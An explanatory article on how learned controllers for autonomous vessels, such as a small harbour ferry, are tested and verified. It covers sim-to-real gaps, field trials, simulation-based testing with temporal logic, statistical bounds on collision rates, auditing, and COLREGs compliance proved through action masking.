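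Simulated boats also tend not to react to the vessel being trained. Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Sea*, trained a policy for a 17-ton vessel among obstacles that travel around fixed loops at constant speed, whatever the vessel does. Real people do react, so if the ferry turns to pass behind a crossing kayak, the kayaker might stop paddling to let it by and end up in its path. If every kayak in training kept going, the policy was never trained on this situation.

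Other vessels may break the collision rules. When two power-driven vessels meet head-on, both should turn to starboard. If a motorboat travelling at 5 m/s fails to turn, it and the ferry close at 7.5 m/s. If the ferry's policy has learned to assume the other vessel will cooperate until the gap is 100 m, the ferry then has 13 seconds left, about half the time it needs to stop. Waltz and Okhrin list vessels that don't cooperate among the practical challenges for autonomous ships.

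### Thrusters and sensors that lag

Slow thrusters lengthen the ferry's stopping distance and make it overshoot its turns. When the bow reaches the intended heading, the policy orders opposite thrust, but the thrusters are still pushing in the original direction, so the bow swings past. The policy then corrects too late in the other direction, and the ferry weaves.

Sensors add their own delay. On the bottle-catching boat, turning an image into a target position took about a quarter of a second. Batista and colleagues attached the time of the image to each detection and corrected for the boat's own motion since then. This works if the target is nearly still, as a bottle is, but a motorboat travelling at 5 m/s would move about 1.25 m during the delay.

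### Randomising the simulator or measuring the vessel

Engineers have two usual remedies for the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation runs on a real vessel. In domain randomisation, the simulator draws a new set of parameters ξ, such as mass, drag and current, from chosen ranges at the start of each training run. Training then looks for the policy π with the highest average reward J over all these simulated vessels:

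maximise over π: E[ J(π, ξ) ]

In system identification, engineers record how the real vessel responds to known commands, then adjust the simulator's parameters ξ until it reproduces the recorded motion. The policy trains on that one simulated vessel, or on small variations of it.

Randomisation covers only the parameters and ranges on the engineers' list. If they vary the ferry's braking between 0.08 and 0.12 m/s², the policy may still fail when weed and a full load reduce it to 0.07. Very wide ranges can produce a policy that is mediocre everywhere. Identification describes the vessel as it was on the day of measurement. Batista's team had to measure thrust again after replacing broken propellers on the research boat it was using. Neither remedy corrects a bad reward or teaches the policy about kayakers.

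### A small catamaran, with and without its lag

The best evidence on these remedies comes from two studies that used the same boat, a 1.35 m, 36 kg catamaran. The earlier study, *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surface Vehicle Control* (Batista, Aravecchia and colleagues, 2025), compared a learned policy with model predictive control at reaching target points up to 10 m away. The policy was trained with heavy randomisation, including variations of up to 50% in thrust and up to 100% in the drag on turning.

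In simulation, each controller attempted 399 combinations of target and starting speed for every setting of the boat. When the team moved the boat's centre of mass sideways by up to 12.5 cm, the learned policy still succeeded almost every time, while the classical controller's success rate fell sharply. On the water, the team first ran both controllers in natural wind, then fixed a 4 kg weight to the boat's right side and towed a net of bottles off-centre, so that the boat pulled to one side.

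| Average on the water | Learned, normal | Learned, disturbed | Classical, normal | Classical, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per metre to the target | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.18 | 1.35 |
| Extra distance travelled (m) | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Thruster effort per metre | 28.6 | 36.2 | 33.5 | 36.5 |

With the weight and net attached, the learned policy was about 8% faster than the classical controller and travelled 79% less extra distance, for almost the same effort, without being told about the load. But the classical controller was a fairly weak baseline. It used a simplified drag model, planned only three seconds ahead and, unlike more advanced versions, could not estimate the load. The paper also doesn't give the number of field runs, so it is hard to know how much of the 8% is due to chance.

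The policy did worse at turning on the spot to reach nearby targets off to one side. It overshot much more on the water than in simulation, whereas the classical controller turned slowly or reversed and reached them. Oscilloscope measurements showed that the boat's microcontroller caused the problem by limiting how fast a command could change. Going from full reverse to full ahead took about two seconds, a delay the training simulator had left out. The study doesn't quantify the overall gap between simulation and field performance because the two sets of tests used different disturbances.

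In the 2026 study, Batista and colleagues added the measured lag to the simulator and gave the policy its own previous commands as an input. They also reduced the randomisation, varying thrust by only 10% and keeping drag fixed. They then ran trials with 15 targets under each of 14 conditions, once in a second simulator and once on the water, which gave 210 matched pairs. A trial succeeded if the boat passed within 15 cm of the target on its first approach.

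In ideal conditions, the boat's average miss was 2 cm in simulation and 4 cm on the water. The policy trained with the lag was tested in twelve conditions, including extra weight, added detection errors and a weakened thruster. It succeeded in all 180 simulated trials and in 179 of 180 on the water. The one failure occurred when the right thruster's command was cut by half, and the boat still reached the target on a later approach.

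For comparison, the team trained a policy without the lag. It succeeded in 14 of 15 simulated trials and 11 of 15 on the water, but used about twice the energy and weaved visibly. When its position data also arrived a tenth of a second late, it succeeded in 10 of 15 trials in simulation and 9 of 15 on the water. The second simulator included the lag, so it revealed the problem before the boat was launched. It may have understated the problem, although the difference between 14 and 11 successes could easily be chance.

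The small gaps may hide larger differences on individual targets. They compare averages over 15 targets, so a target where the real boat did better can cancel out one where it did worse. Still, there is strong evidence that, for this boat and this task, modelling one component properly mattered more than anything else the team tested.

In the final stage, the boat searched for real bottles with its own camera, in areas of up to 15 by 30 m. It caught 35 of 40 by itself over five runs. The other five drifted out of the area, and a person steered the boat to fetch them. The main weakness here was that the simple program that chose which bottle to pursue kept no record of bottles that had left the camera's view.

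### Fitting a simulator to a boat on a river

Sheltraw, Lazouski and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real RL for ASVs using SysID*, studied how well system identification works when engineers start without knowing a boat's drag or thrust. They first estimated the parameters of a BlueBoat, a commercial craft about a metre long, from a computer model of its hull and recordings of a few simple manoeuvres. A search program then adjusted nine parameters, each by up to 30%, to make the simulated boat follow the recorded tracks more closely.

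The team tested the policies on a river in calm weather, with three path-following runs and four station-keeping runs for each policy. Training on the adjusted simulator instead of the first estimates reduced the typical position error in station-keeping from 1.07 m to 0.39 m, which is still more than a third of the boat's length. The path-following error barely changed, from 0.423 m to 0.417 m.

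A policy trained on a simulator fitted to a single zigzag manoeuvre earned similar rewards in training, but on the river it missed a turn and had a typical error of 2.9 m, so its good score in simulation did not predict the failure. Another policy, trained with wider randomisation, also did worse than the best one, with errors of 0.55 m in path following and 0.64 m in station-keeping. This is weak evidence against wide randomisation in general, because the team's method varied some parameters by 30% and others by less than 3%.

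Five of the nine fitted values ended up almost exactly at the 30% limit, so the best match may lie outside the permitted range. For the same hull, the full procedure lowered the drag on turning by 30%, while the fit to the zigzag alone raised it by 30%. The search may therefore be compensating for faults elsewhere in the simulator, so the fitted values can't be treated as measurements of the boat.

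Sheltraw and colleagues report how much the field errors shrank but don't give the corresponding errors in simulation, so the size of the remaining gap between the two is unknown. They also didn't run a classical controller for comparison.

### A 17-ton vessel among real ships

Cui and colleagues ran the trial closest to the ferry in scale, since MF Estelle displaces 18 tonnes. Their policy picks one of 18 headings every second, and a conventional controller turns the choice into throttle and rudder commands. Before the policy chooses, a separate check removes headings that would soon lead to a collision. The team randomised the current's direction and strength in training, and gave the policy a short history of observations so that it could infer the current.

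In simulation, the policy reached its goal in 93% of voyages along a coastline and 90% of voyages into a port. A classical controller that rules out velocities leading to a collision did so in 70% and 67%. These figures come from only ten simulated voyages per scenario for each controller tested. A failure rate of 7 to 10% would be unacceptable for a ferry, even if some of the failures were timeouts.

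At sea, the vessel travelled at a fixed 10 knots with a qualified operator in the cabin. The coastline and fixed obstacles existed only on the computer's map, while real ships were added from their AIS signals. The full policy followed smooth tracks to the goal without a collision. A version trained without randomisation oscillated, and one without the history of observations steered erratically and collided. These comparisons support using both randomisation and the observation history. But the paper shows example tracks without reporting the number of sea runs or a success rate, so readers can't calculate a sim-to-real gap from it.

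### Conditions nobody has tried

None of the four studies had passengers aboard, and none reports an encounter with a swimmer or a kayak. The catamaran trials took place in water free of obstacles, and Batista and colleagues say their policy has no explicit obstacle avoidance. The 17-ton vessel sailed near real traffic, but Cui and colleagues don't report how many ships it met, how close they came or whether any broke the rules. The vessel's speed was fixed, so the policy could not slow it down to give way.

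The bottle study did test poorer sensing. The policy trained with the lag succeeded in every trial with position data a tenth of a second late, and in every trial with target positions shifted by up to 50 pixels in the image. However, sensing errors matter less when catching a bottle because they shrink as the boat approaches. Ordinary camera errors misplace a bottle 6 m away by about a metre, but one within 2 m by less than 10 cm. The ferry, by contrast, has to determine whether a swimmer is ahead while it still has 31 m to stop. The catamaran also had its own position to within about 2 cm throughout, and no trial tested the loss of that signal.

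The trials were also too short to show how a policy would perform after months of service, as the hull fouls and the thrusters wear. The bottle-catching runs all took place in one day, and each station-keeping run on the river lasted 45 seconds.

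## What testing can establish before deployment

Trials on the water consist of a few hundred short runs in a handful of places. The full test campaign covers far more situations, mostly in simulation. Engineers define the operating envelope, generate encounters inside it, simulate them, score every run and search for encounters that score worse. They then repeat a sample of the encounters with real hardware and on the water.

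Even a large test campaign leaves gaps that a proof would close. But Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* that simulated tests scale to a whole vessel with all its software much better than proofs do. Most evidence about complete systems therefore comes from tests.

### Generating the encounters

Suppose the ferry's envelope is a harbour crossing in daylight, with wind up to 10 m/s and current up to 0.4 m/s. An encounter with one motorboat takes at least eight numbers to describe: the boat's starting distance, bearing, heading and speed, and the speed and direction of the wind and the current. Trying ten values of each gives 100 million encounters. A second motorboat adds four numbers and raises the total to a trillion encounters.

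Engineers test a sample of the possible conditions. Latin hypercube sampling divides each variable's range into as many equal slices as there are runs and uses every slice once, so 100 runs include 100 different wind speeds. Sobol sequences place new points in the gaps between earlier ones. Both methods spread the tests evenly, so most runs can end up covering encounters where little happens.

People choose some test cases by hand. Costello and Xu, in *Generating certification evidence for the certification of collision avoidance* (2023), tested a set of avoidance rules for uncrewed US Navy vessels on scenarios used to certify human navigators. They also applied the rules to a fatal Navy accident and concluded that the rules would have prevented the collision. Such cases belong in any test campaign, but passing them is weaker evidence for a neural network than for an officer, who also has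 years of experience to draw on in situations the exam doesn't cover. Costello and Xu also assume only two vessels, in sight of each other and far from land, conditions that rarely hold in a harbour.

The encounters then run in a simulator. *Towards simulation-based verification of autonomous navigation systems* describes the simulator's main parts: a "digital twin" that models the ship with all its sensors and thrusters, a virtual world with weather, charts and traffic, and a program that generates the tests and scores them. The modules often come from different companies, which may not want to reveal their code. In co-simulation, each company supplies a module with its code hidden, and the modules exchange only inputs and outputs at set times. Sitorus and colleagues point out that failures can arise between modules that each work correctly, so testing each one separately isn't enough.

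### Scoring a run

With thousands of runs, a computer has to do the scoring, so it needs requirements in an exact form. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. In STL, the requirement that the distance to the other vessel always stays above d is

G (distance > d)

where G, for "globally", means at every moment of the run. The formula also has a robustness value ρ, which is the smallest margin over the run:

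ρ = minimum over t of (distance(t) − d)

Suppose the minimum distance d is 20 m, and the simulator records distances of 48, 26 and 35 m as a motorboat goes past the ferry. The margins are 28, 6 and 15 m, so the robustness ρ is the smallest of these, 6 m, and the ferry passes the test. If the middle distance had been 17 m, ρ would be −3 m and the ferry would fail. ρ is more useful than a pass alone because it shows which of two successful runs came closer to failing. When a test combines two requirements with "and", its robustness is the lower of their two values.

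The score depends on choices about sampling and weighting. If the simulator recorded distances only every ten seconds, a motorboat and the ferry closing at 7.5 m/s would get 75 m closer between readings, and ρ might not include their closest approach. If a test combines clearance in metres with lateness in seconds, somebody has to decide how many seconds of lateness count as much as a metre of clearance.

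Compliance with the COLREGs is harder to score than distance. *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems* (Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues, 2025) lists "ample time", "readily apparent" and "good seamanship" among the terms that are hard to define exactly. A limit that suits one ship can be wrong for another. In simulations reported in *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (Krasowski, Schärdinger and colleagues, 2025), a 305 m tanker followed the give-way rule for crossings in 89% of encounters when it had 90 seconds to complete its manoeuvre, and in 98% when it had 105 seconds. A tester who saw only the 89% could have blamed the steering for violations that mostly came from the time limit and the tanker's slow turning.

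(Engineers can also use formalised rules as constraints on what a controller may do, which is a matter for proof.)

### Searching for failures

An even sample of 1,000 encounters might miss a failure. *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (Torben et al., 2022) uses the robustness scores from earlier tests to choose the next one. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar encounters get similar scores. The model estimates the score of every encounter not yet run, and the uncertainty of each estimate grows with the encounter's distance from the tests already done.

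Suppose the model estimates a robustness of 8 m for an encounter with a motorboat at 4 m/s, with a standard deviation of 1 m, and 5 m for one at 6 m/s, with a standard deviation of 4 m. Two standard deviations below these estimates, the robustness is 6 m for the first encounter and −3 m for the second, so the program runs the second. It then adds the true robustness to the model and chooses again. Torben's method continues until it finds a failure or until the model's uncertainty is low enough across the whole range of encounters.

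The team tried this on a collision-avoidance system for a small high-speed vessel, with STL requirements for keeping a safe distance, completing the mission and following the COLREGs. The method covered the chosen range in feasible time and found failures that the team said would have been hard to find by hand or by brute force. The later paper *Development and testing of a risk-based control system for autonomous ships* uses the same combination of temporal logic and Gaussian processes to check a controller that weighs risk while sailing, then compares it with a crewed ship on two coastal routes.

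The model's confidence depends on the assumption that scores change smoothly. A learned policy might pass ahead of a motorboat travelling at 5.0 m/s and behind one at 5.1 m/s, but do neither at some speed in between. If the resulting dip in the score is narrow enough to fall between two tests, the model will assign high confidence to a wrong prediction. Torben's method therefore gives stronger evidence when it finds a failure than when it finds none, especially if the controller is a neural network.

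Adaptive stress testing goes further by letting the other vessels change course during the run. A second learned program controls them and is rewarded for causing a failure in a plausible way. The formal aim is to find the most probable of all the disturbances that lead to a failure. Suppose a motorboat could hit the ferry either by making three strange turns in a row, each with a probability of 1%, or by failing to give way, with a probability of 2%. The three turns together have a probability of one in a million, so engineers should fix the second case first.

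Sitorus and colleagues apply the method to a ship that meets several adversarial ships at once. Their testing program receives only the data that the sealed modules expose, so it uses a memory of earlier observations to infer the rest. It is rewarded for steering the other ships towards an interception but penalised for abrupt turns, because a ship that zigzags into a collision is not a realistic test. The trained program also worked on traffic patterns it had not trained on and against a different version of the collision-avoidance system, so developers could reuse it after an update.

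Some collisions are entirely the attacker's fault. A motorboat at 10 m/s that chases a ferry moving at 2.5 m/s will catch it whatever the ferry does. Before blaming the controller, a tester should check whether any sequence of commands would have avoided the collision.

A search also can't give a collision rate. If it produces 12 collisions in 200 runs, that doesn't mean the ferry has a 6% chance of colliding, because the search favors scenarios likely to cause collisions. Sitorus and colleagues treat finding a failure, finding the likeliest failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks. They also write that testers deem a system safe if a limited search finds no failure, or if the estimated probability is low enough. The first criterion is weak because a poor search can also find no failure.

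### Traffic that reacts

Simulated traffic that never reacts to the vessel can hide dangers, such as a kayaker who responds to it by no longer paddling. It can also make a controller look worse than it is, because real skippers usually give way when they are required to.

Krasowski and colleagues built their Intelligent Sailing Model to simulate traffic that responds to other ships. At every step, a simulated ship checks whether it is in a head-on, crossing or overtaking encounter. If it must give way, it sets new waypoints that lead it around the other ship, for instance by turning right to pass behind a vessel crossing from starboard. If it has priority, it holds its course and speed. A model predictive controller then follows the waypoints within the limits of that type of ship, so an engineer can see why the ship turned.

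The team simulated 2,000 encounters in which two ships would have met if each had taken its shortest path. When both ships used the model, none collided. When one used the model and the other followed a fixed track, 2.8% of the encounters ended in a collision for a container ship and 4.1% for the tanker. In every collision, the ship using the model had priority and the other failed to give way. A developer who tested only against fixed tracks would therefore record collisions that would not have happened if the other ship had given way.

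Still, the campaign should include those encounters, because real skippers break the rules. The reacting ships had no emergency manoeuvre for that case, and the team names this as the next thing to add. The model also covers only power-driven ships on the open sea, without wind or waves. A test of the ferry would need models of kayakers and swimmers, who move differently from ships, and would need to include people who give way, give way late or never notice the ferry.

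### Recorded traffic from the Singapore Strait

Recorded ship movements are another source of realistic traffic. *JAXNAVISIM* (Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator built from about 141 million AIS records of more than 30,000 vessels in eight busy parts of the Singapore Strait. A learned policy takes over one recorded ship and makes a steering decision every 10 seconds, heading for the place where the real ship anchored or left the area. The other ships repeat their recorded tracks or, in some tests, use the same policy.

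The benchmark counts how often the ship gets within a set distance of its goal, usually 100 m, and how often its hull overlaps another. It also measures the closest approach and the distance from the track the real ship took. The policies learned from traffic in January to September and faced traffic from October to December. The results for one of the four anchorage areas, with 7,600 test voyages, show how little one measure reveals about another:

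| Controller | Reached its goal | Collided | Average distance from the real track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts its whole track once, at the start | 53% | 24% | 17 m |
| Imitates recorded ships step by step | 89% | 20% | 23 m |
| Reinforcement learning on the same records | 92% | 20% | 24 m |
| Imitation, plus a check for collisions | 90% | 1% | 23 m |

Across the four anchorages, the policy trained to imitate real ships collided in 20 to 45% of voyages. In the worst anchorage, its typical closest approach was 8.5 m, compared with 76 m for the real ships. Reinforcement learning improved the arrival rate but left the collision rate almost unchanged. The controller that stayed closest to the real tracks reached its goal least often. A company that reported only arrivals or tracking error could therefore make a dangerous policy look good.

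The added check predicts where nearby ships will be if they keep their speed and course, and replaces commands that would lead to a collision. It cut the collision rate to 1–3% in all four areas, but this benefit disappeared when Pham and colleagues added independent errors of 10 m or more to the positions. A simulator that supplies perfect positions would therefore have given a very misleading result.

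None of these percentages is a forecast for real ships. In the anchorage tests, the recorded ships could not react to the ship under test, though this matters less because most of them were at anchor. The ship under test had no realistic limits on acceleration, which probably made collisions easier to avoid. The records give positions about three minutes apart, joined by straight lines, and omit boats without AIS. Pham and colleagues state that the benchmark does not validate a policy for operating a vessel.

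### How many encounters are enough

Suppose the ferry meets n vessels without a collision. If each encounter is independent and has the same collision probability p, the chance of this happening is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A large p would make such a clean record unlikely. To find the largest p that is still credible with 95% confidence, set the chance to 5% and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Krasowski and colleagues also tested their model on 49 encounters from real traffic and saw no collisions, which by this rule is compatible with a collision rate of up to about 6%. Even if none of the 400 crossings in Zeabuz's three-week trial ended in a collision, the bound would be 3/400, or about 1 in 130 crossings.

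Showing that the ferry collides in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters takes about 30,000 encounters without a collision. If the ferry meets 20 vessels a day, that takes 1,500 days, or about four years. A single collision would raise the requirement to about 47,000 encounters, or six and a half years. 1 in 10,000 is not a strict target, since a ferry with that rate would have a collision every 500 days on average. Showing a rate below 1 in a million would take a single ferry about 410 years.

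Ten identical ferries could collect the 30,000 encounters in five months, but only if they all run the same software in similar waters. Repeated encounters with the same commuters in the same motorboats on calm June mornings are also not independent. They provide less information than the same number of independent encounters would, and almost none about how the ferries would perform on a November evening.

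### When the network changes

The bound applies only to the network that controlled the vessel in those encounters. Retraining changes the network's weights, which can alter its commands in situations unrelated to the reason for the update. For example, a policy retrained to handle ferry wakes better might pass closer to kayaks. Sheltraw's river trials showed that a good score in training does not rule out such problems. After retraining, p is a new unknown, and the four years of evidence no longer bound it.

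Vasanthan and colleagues, who work at the classification society DNV, expect developers to keep updating such software throughout its life. They add that a system that keeps learning in service may drift from its approved behaviour. They think assessment may therefore have to continue after the first approval.

Simulation makes retesting a new network easier, since a developer can repeat the whole simulated campaign on it, starting with every encounter that an older version failed. But if the developer also trained the new network on those encounters, passing them shows only that the training worked on them, so the campaign also needs encounters the network was not trained on. A stress-testing program trained against the old controller may also keep testing for old weaknesses and miss new ones.

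### Auditors and human testers

Someone outside the company has to judge the results, usually without being able to interpret the network. *VerifAI* (Stach, Koch and colleagues, 2024) proposes a procedure that the German maritime agency BSH and the research centre Fraunhofer CML developed together. The procedure tests whether a system works without examining how it works. The manufacturer divides the system into modules and states each one's operating envelope, expected output for each input, measure of success and development data. The auditor first checks that this description is complete. The auditor then obtains different test data, because results on the development data would overstate the network's performance, and measures each module against its criteria. Finally, the auditor decides what will trigger a new audit, such as a software update or a change in the waters where the vessel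 operates.

The ban on reusing development data is probably the most valuable part. The modular approach is more doubtful. It saves work by letting the auditor recheck only the module that changed, but an updated camera module may send the policy inputs it has never received before. An object detector also has a right answer for each image, while a steering policy may have several acceptable commands that can only be judged by where they lead, so scoring whole runs suits the policy better.

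Contracts between modules might help. A contract states what a module may assume and what it must then guarantee, for example that the planner keeps 20 m from other boats if their reported positions are correct to within 2 m. *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design and Simulation-based Verification* (Glomsrud et al., 2024) applies contracts to collision avoidance. Simulated tests then provide evidence that the module meets its contract, although Glomsrud et al. say that assurance also needs formal evidence.

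Vasanthan and colleagues say that when a program generates, runs and scores the tests, the human tester still sets up and watches the process, questions its results, spot-checks individual runs and adds cases from experience, such as known accidents. The tester learns where the system is weak by doing this work. They also warn that testers take over some of the responsibility that navigators used to have, and will need better tools and training for it.

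Their paper is an argument and includes no experiment on how well people do this job. The rule of three suggests that spot checks alone provide limited assurance. A tester who replays 300 randomly chosen runs and finds every score correct has shown only that fewer than 1% of scores are wrong. In a campaign of 100,000 runs, nearly 1,000 scores could still be wrong. The tester's time is better spent on the runs with the lowest robustness and on encounters the program didn't generate.

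### When simulation can replace time on the water

Developers can simulate dangerous encounters rather than wait for them to happen by chance, as the four-year estimate assumes. Suppose again that a swimmer crosses the ferry's path once in 10,000 crossings. A developer simulates 1,500 crossings with a swimmer in the path, and the ferry hits none of them. By the rule of three, the chance of hitting a swimmer who is in the path is below 3/1,500, or 0.2%. Multiplied by 1 in 10,000, this gives less than one such accident per 5 million crossings. Establishing the same bound through ordinary sailing would take 15 million crossings without such an accident.

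Computing power isn't much of an obstacle to simulated testing. Pham's simulator ran about 22,000 ten-second steps per second on a consumer graphics card, or some 62 hours of sailing every second, with a learned policy choosing every command. Simulating 30,000 ten-minute encounters would take less than a minute and a half. Simulating camera images or detailed water forces would be far slower, but still much faster than sailing.

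The calculation holds only if the simulator is right about how often swimmers appear and what happens when they do. If there are ten times as many swimmers as the developer assumed, the bound weakens to one accident in 500,000 crossings. What happens when they appear includes whether the camera sees a head among small waves and how quickly the real thrusters reverse. If the simulated camera always detects the swimmer, 1,500 successes are evidence about steering but not about detection. DNV has promoted simulated testing for years but doesn't claim that it can fully replace real-life testing. DNV's *Proving the case for simulation-based testing* argues that real-life testing alone can't provide the assurance needed, and *Towards simulation-based verification of autonomous navigation systems* calls for large-scale simulation in addition to real-life testing.

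Engineers need real equipment to check the simulator. They can first connect the ferry's actual computer to simulated sensors and thrusters, which reveals delays in the software. They can then use a scale model in a test basin. *Digital-physical testbed for ship autonomy studies in the Marine Cybernetics Laboratory basin* (2025) describes one where the same software stack runs a simulation and a model ship, and where another team has tested automatic docking. But a hull at one-ninth scale moves three times as fast relative to its size, so a quarter-second camera delay affects the model as much as a three-quarter-second delay would affect the ferry.

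The last tests are matched trials on the water. The ferry repeats some of the simulated encounters, and engineers compare the robustness values run by run. If the real ferry comes up to 5 m closer to the other boat than the simulated one did, a simulated margin of 6 m could leave only 1 m, and a simulated margin of 3 m can't count as a pass.

Nobody can stage the most important cases with real swimmers. Engineers can tow a floating dummy across the ferry's path, or add virtual boats to its map as Cui's team did with obstacles, but the dummy doesn't behave like a panicking swimmer, and the virtual boats don't test whether the camera can detect real ones. The simulator is therefore hardest to check in the encounters where it would save the most time at sea.

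## What can be proved about a learned controller

A million simulated encounters can still miss one, with conditions between those tested, in which the vessel turns the wrong way. A proof covers every encounter that a mathematical model allows, but no others. Engineers have to write this model, which describes how the vessel and the traffic can move, and a specification, which states what must never happen or must eventually happen. The proof shows that every behaviour the model allows meets the specification.

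In a simple case, the specification is that the ferry never hits the quay, and the model is that full reverse slows it by at least 0.08 m/s every second. From speed v, the ferry then stops within v² / (2 × 0.08) metres, which is 39 m at 2.5 m/s. A program orders full reverse as soon as the quay is that close. If the ferry starts outside this distance, it stops in time from all of the infinitely many combinations of speed and position. The proof holds whatever steers the ferry before that point, including a neural network. But if weed lowers the braking to 0.07 m/s², the ferry needs 45 m and the proof no longer applies.

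The most complete proof for vessels in traffic similarly relies on restricting what the policy may command, without changing the network's weights.

### The COLREGs as formulas

Krasowski and Althoff present this proof in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*. They begin by writing the COLREGs in temporal logic, the kind of language that testers also use to score simulated runs. G again means "at every moment", and F means "at some moment within the stated interval". With the times used in their experiments, the rule for giving way to a crossing vessel is roughly

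G ( crossing persists ⇒ F[0, 130 s] (turn to starboard) and F[60 s, 200 s] (no collision course) )

A crossing "persists" if it would last for 60 seconds with both ships holding course and speed. The ship must then turn to starboard by at least 20 degrees within 130 seconds. At some moment between 60 and 200 seconds, it must also not be on a collision course, looking 420 seconds ahead. These numbers are an interpretation of the COLREGs, which don't specify them, and a regulator who disagreed could change them without rewriting the formula.

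Similar formulas cover head-on meetings and overtaking. Another requires the stand-on vessel, the one with priority, to keep its course. The last covers emergencies where the other ship fails to act and a collision is close.

The rules need a ranking because a ship's duties can change during an encounter. The emergency rule comes first, the three give-way rules share second place, and the duty to hold course comes last. Krasowski and Althoff encode this ranking in a statechart, a diagram of modes with conditions for switching between them. The statechart has six modes: no conflict, holding course, three for giving way, and emergency. They prove that two ships can be in at most one kind of encounter at a time, so the chart never requires two manoeuvres at once. They also prove that a ship following the chart obeys all the formulas in their ranked order.

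### Where the other ship could be

The chart switches to emergency when the other ship could cause a collision soon, whatever it does. To check this, the method computes the other ship's reachable set, meaning all the states it could be in after a given time. It treats the ship as a point that can accelerate in any direction by up to 0.045 m/s², with a top speed of 10 m/s. After t seconds, the point can be anywhere within

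½ × 0.045 × t²

metres of where it would have been at constant velocity. That is 81 m after a minute. After three minutes it would be 729 m, though the speed limit makes the set somewhat smaller. The method then enlarges the set by the ship's hull in every direction it could be facing. If the controlled ship, holding its course and speed, would touch this area at any time in the next 180 seconds, the chart switches to emergency.

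The set is valid only if the limits cover everything the other ship can do. The limits can be tight for large ships on the open sea, but small boats are much more agile. A motorboat that can change its velocity by 1 m/s every second could be up to 50 m from its expected position after ten seconds. In the time the ferry needs to stop, the motorboat's reachable set would fill a narrow channel, so the ferry would almost always be in an emergency.

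### Leaving the policy only verified commands

The policy chooses every ten seconds from about 50 commands, most of them combinations of an acceleration and a turning rate. Action masking removes every command that the method hasn't verified as compliant. When there is no conflict, the policy may choose any normal command. When the vessel must hold course, only one command remains. In an emergency, a separate controller takes over.

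When the ship must give way, a search program looks for permitted manoeuvres. It starts with commands that turn the ship far enough in the required direction and simulates each for 40 seconds. The simulation assumes that the other ship keeps its course and speed, and adds a safety margin around that ship's hull. A manoeuvre passes if the give-way ship stays outside this margin and the two ships end up off a collision course. Otherwise, the program extends the manoeuvre by 40 seconds at a time, up to 200 seconds, with the ship either continuing to turn or going straight. The policy then chooses from the manoeuvres that passed.

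The guarantee therefore comes from the mask, not the network. A program that chose randomly among the permitted commands would obey the same rules, but it would rarely reach its destination.

The emergency controller, which acts when the other ship breaks the rules, has no such guarantee. If the other ship is nearly dead ahead and approaching, the controller turns 90 degrees. If the other ship is almost astern and speeding up would be enough to get clear, it speeds up. Otherwise, it steers for a point behind the other ship's stern. Krasowski and Althoff say they cannot verify that these actions minimise risk, because the COLREGs do not define minimising risk.

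### Results against unmasked policies

The team built 2,000 encounters between a 175 m container ship and one other vessel, using 70% for training and the rest for testing. They trained three types of policy, ten of each, for three million steps. The first type received no reward for following the COLREGs, the second received one, and the third had both the reward and the mask from the start. The team also tried adding the mask to the first two types after training.

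| Policy | Reached goal | Collided | Rule violations per voyage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No COLREGs reward, no mask | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 |
| COLREGs reward, no mask | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 |
| COLREGs reward, masked from the start | 86.3% | 0% | 0 |
| No COLREGs reward, mask added later | 44.0% | 0% | 0 |
| COLREGs reward, mask added later | 47.6% | 0% | 0 |

Rewarding the policy for following the rules barely reduced violations, while the mask eliminated them but lowered the arrival rate by about four points. Adding the mask after training roughly halved the arrival rate, probably because it put the policies in situations they had rarely encountered. A developer who plans to use a mask should therefore train with it.

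The proof explains why the table shows no violations, but the absence of collisions is only an observation. By the rule of three, 600 test encounters without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 1 in 200 for any one policy. The other vessel also kept a nearly constant course and speed, so these encounters didn't test the emergency controller against a ship that swerves.

In 49 further encounters taken from recorded traffic off the US coast, the unmasked policies collided in 0.41% of runs and the masked policies never collided. Adding the mask late reduced arrivals by only two to five points there, because the encounters were less critical.

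### What the proof assumes

Krasowski and Althoff explicitly assume that there are exactly two ships, both power-driven, on the open sea with no fixed obstacles or traffic lanes. They assume that the controlled ship moves as its equations predict, turning and accelerating as commanded, with no drift from wind or current. They also assume that the controller receives the other ship's exact position, heading and speed, and that no collision rule applies at the start.

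A harbour ferry would violate nearly all of these. Measurement error alone can reverse what the mask permits. The experiments use a 5-degree tolerance for a head-on meeting. Suppose a motorboat approaches the ferry head-on, slightly to port, and the radar's estimate of its heading is off by 6 degrees. The chart could then classify the meeting as a crossing in which the ferry has priority. The ferry should turn to starboard, but the mask would permit it only to hold course until the emergency check intervened.

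There is also no proof that the rules can always be satisfied. The time limits were chosen by hand so that the chart detects encounters early enough to finish a manoeuvre. A proof that these limits always work is left to future research.

### When three vessels meet

The restriction to two ships comes from the COLREGs. If a motorboat is overtaking the ferry on its starboard side while a second boat crosses from starboard ahead, the ferry must hold its course and speed for the overtaking boat but give way to the crossing boat, normally by turning to starboard. It can't do both, and the turn would take it across the overtaking boat's path. The COLREGs put avoiding a collision above strict compliance with the rules for each encounter, but they don't specify which of the two duties to break.

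Recent work has gone in two directions. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* uses Krasowski and Althoff's three give-way formulas to search for failures, which improves training but provides no guarantee. In *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026), Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, including Krasowski and Althoff, address the three-vessel problem directly.

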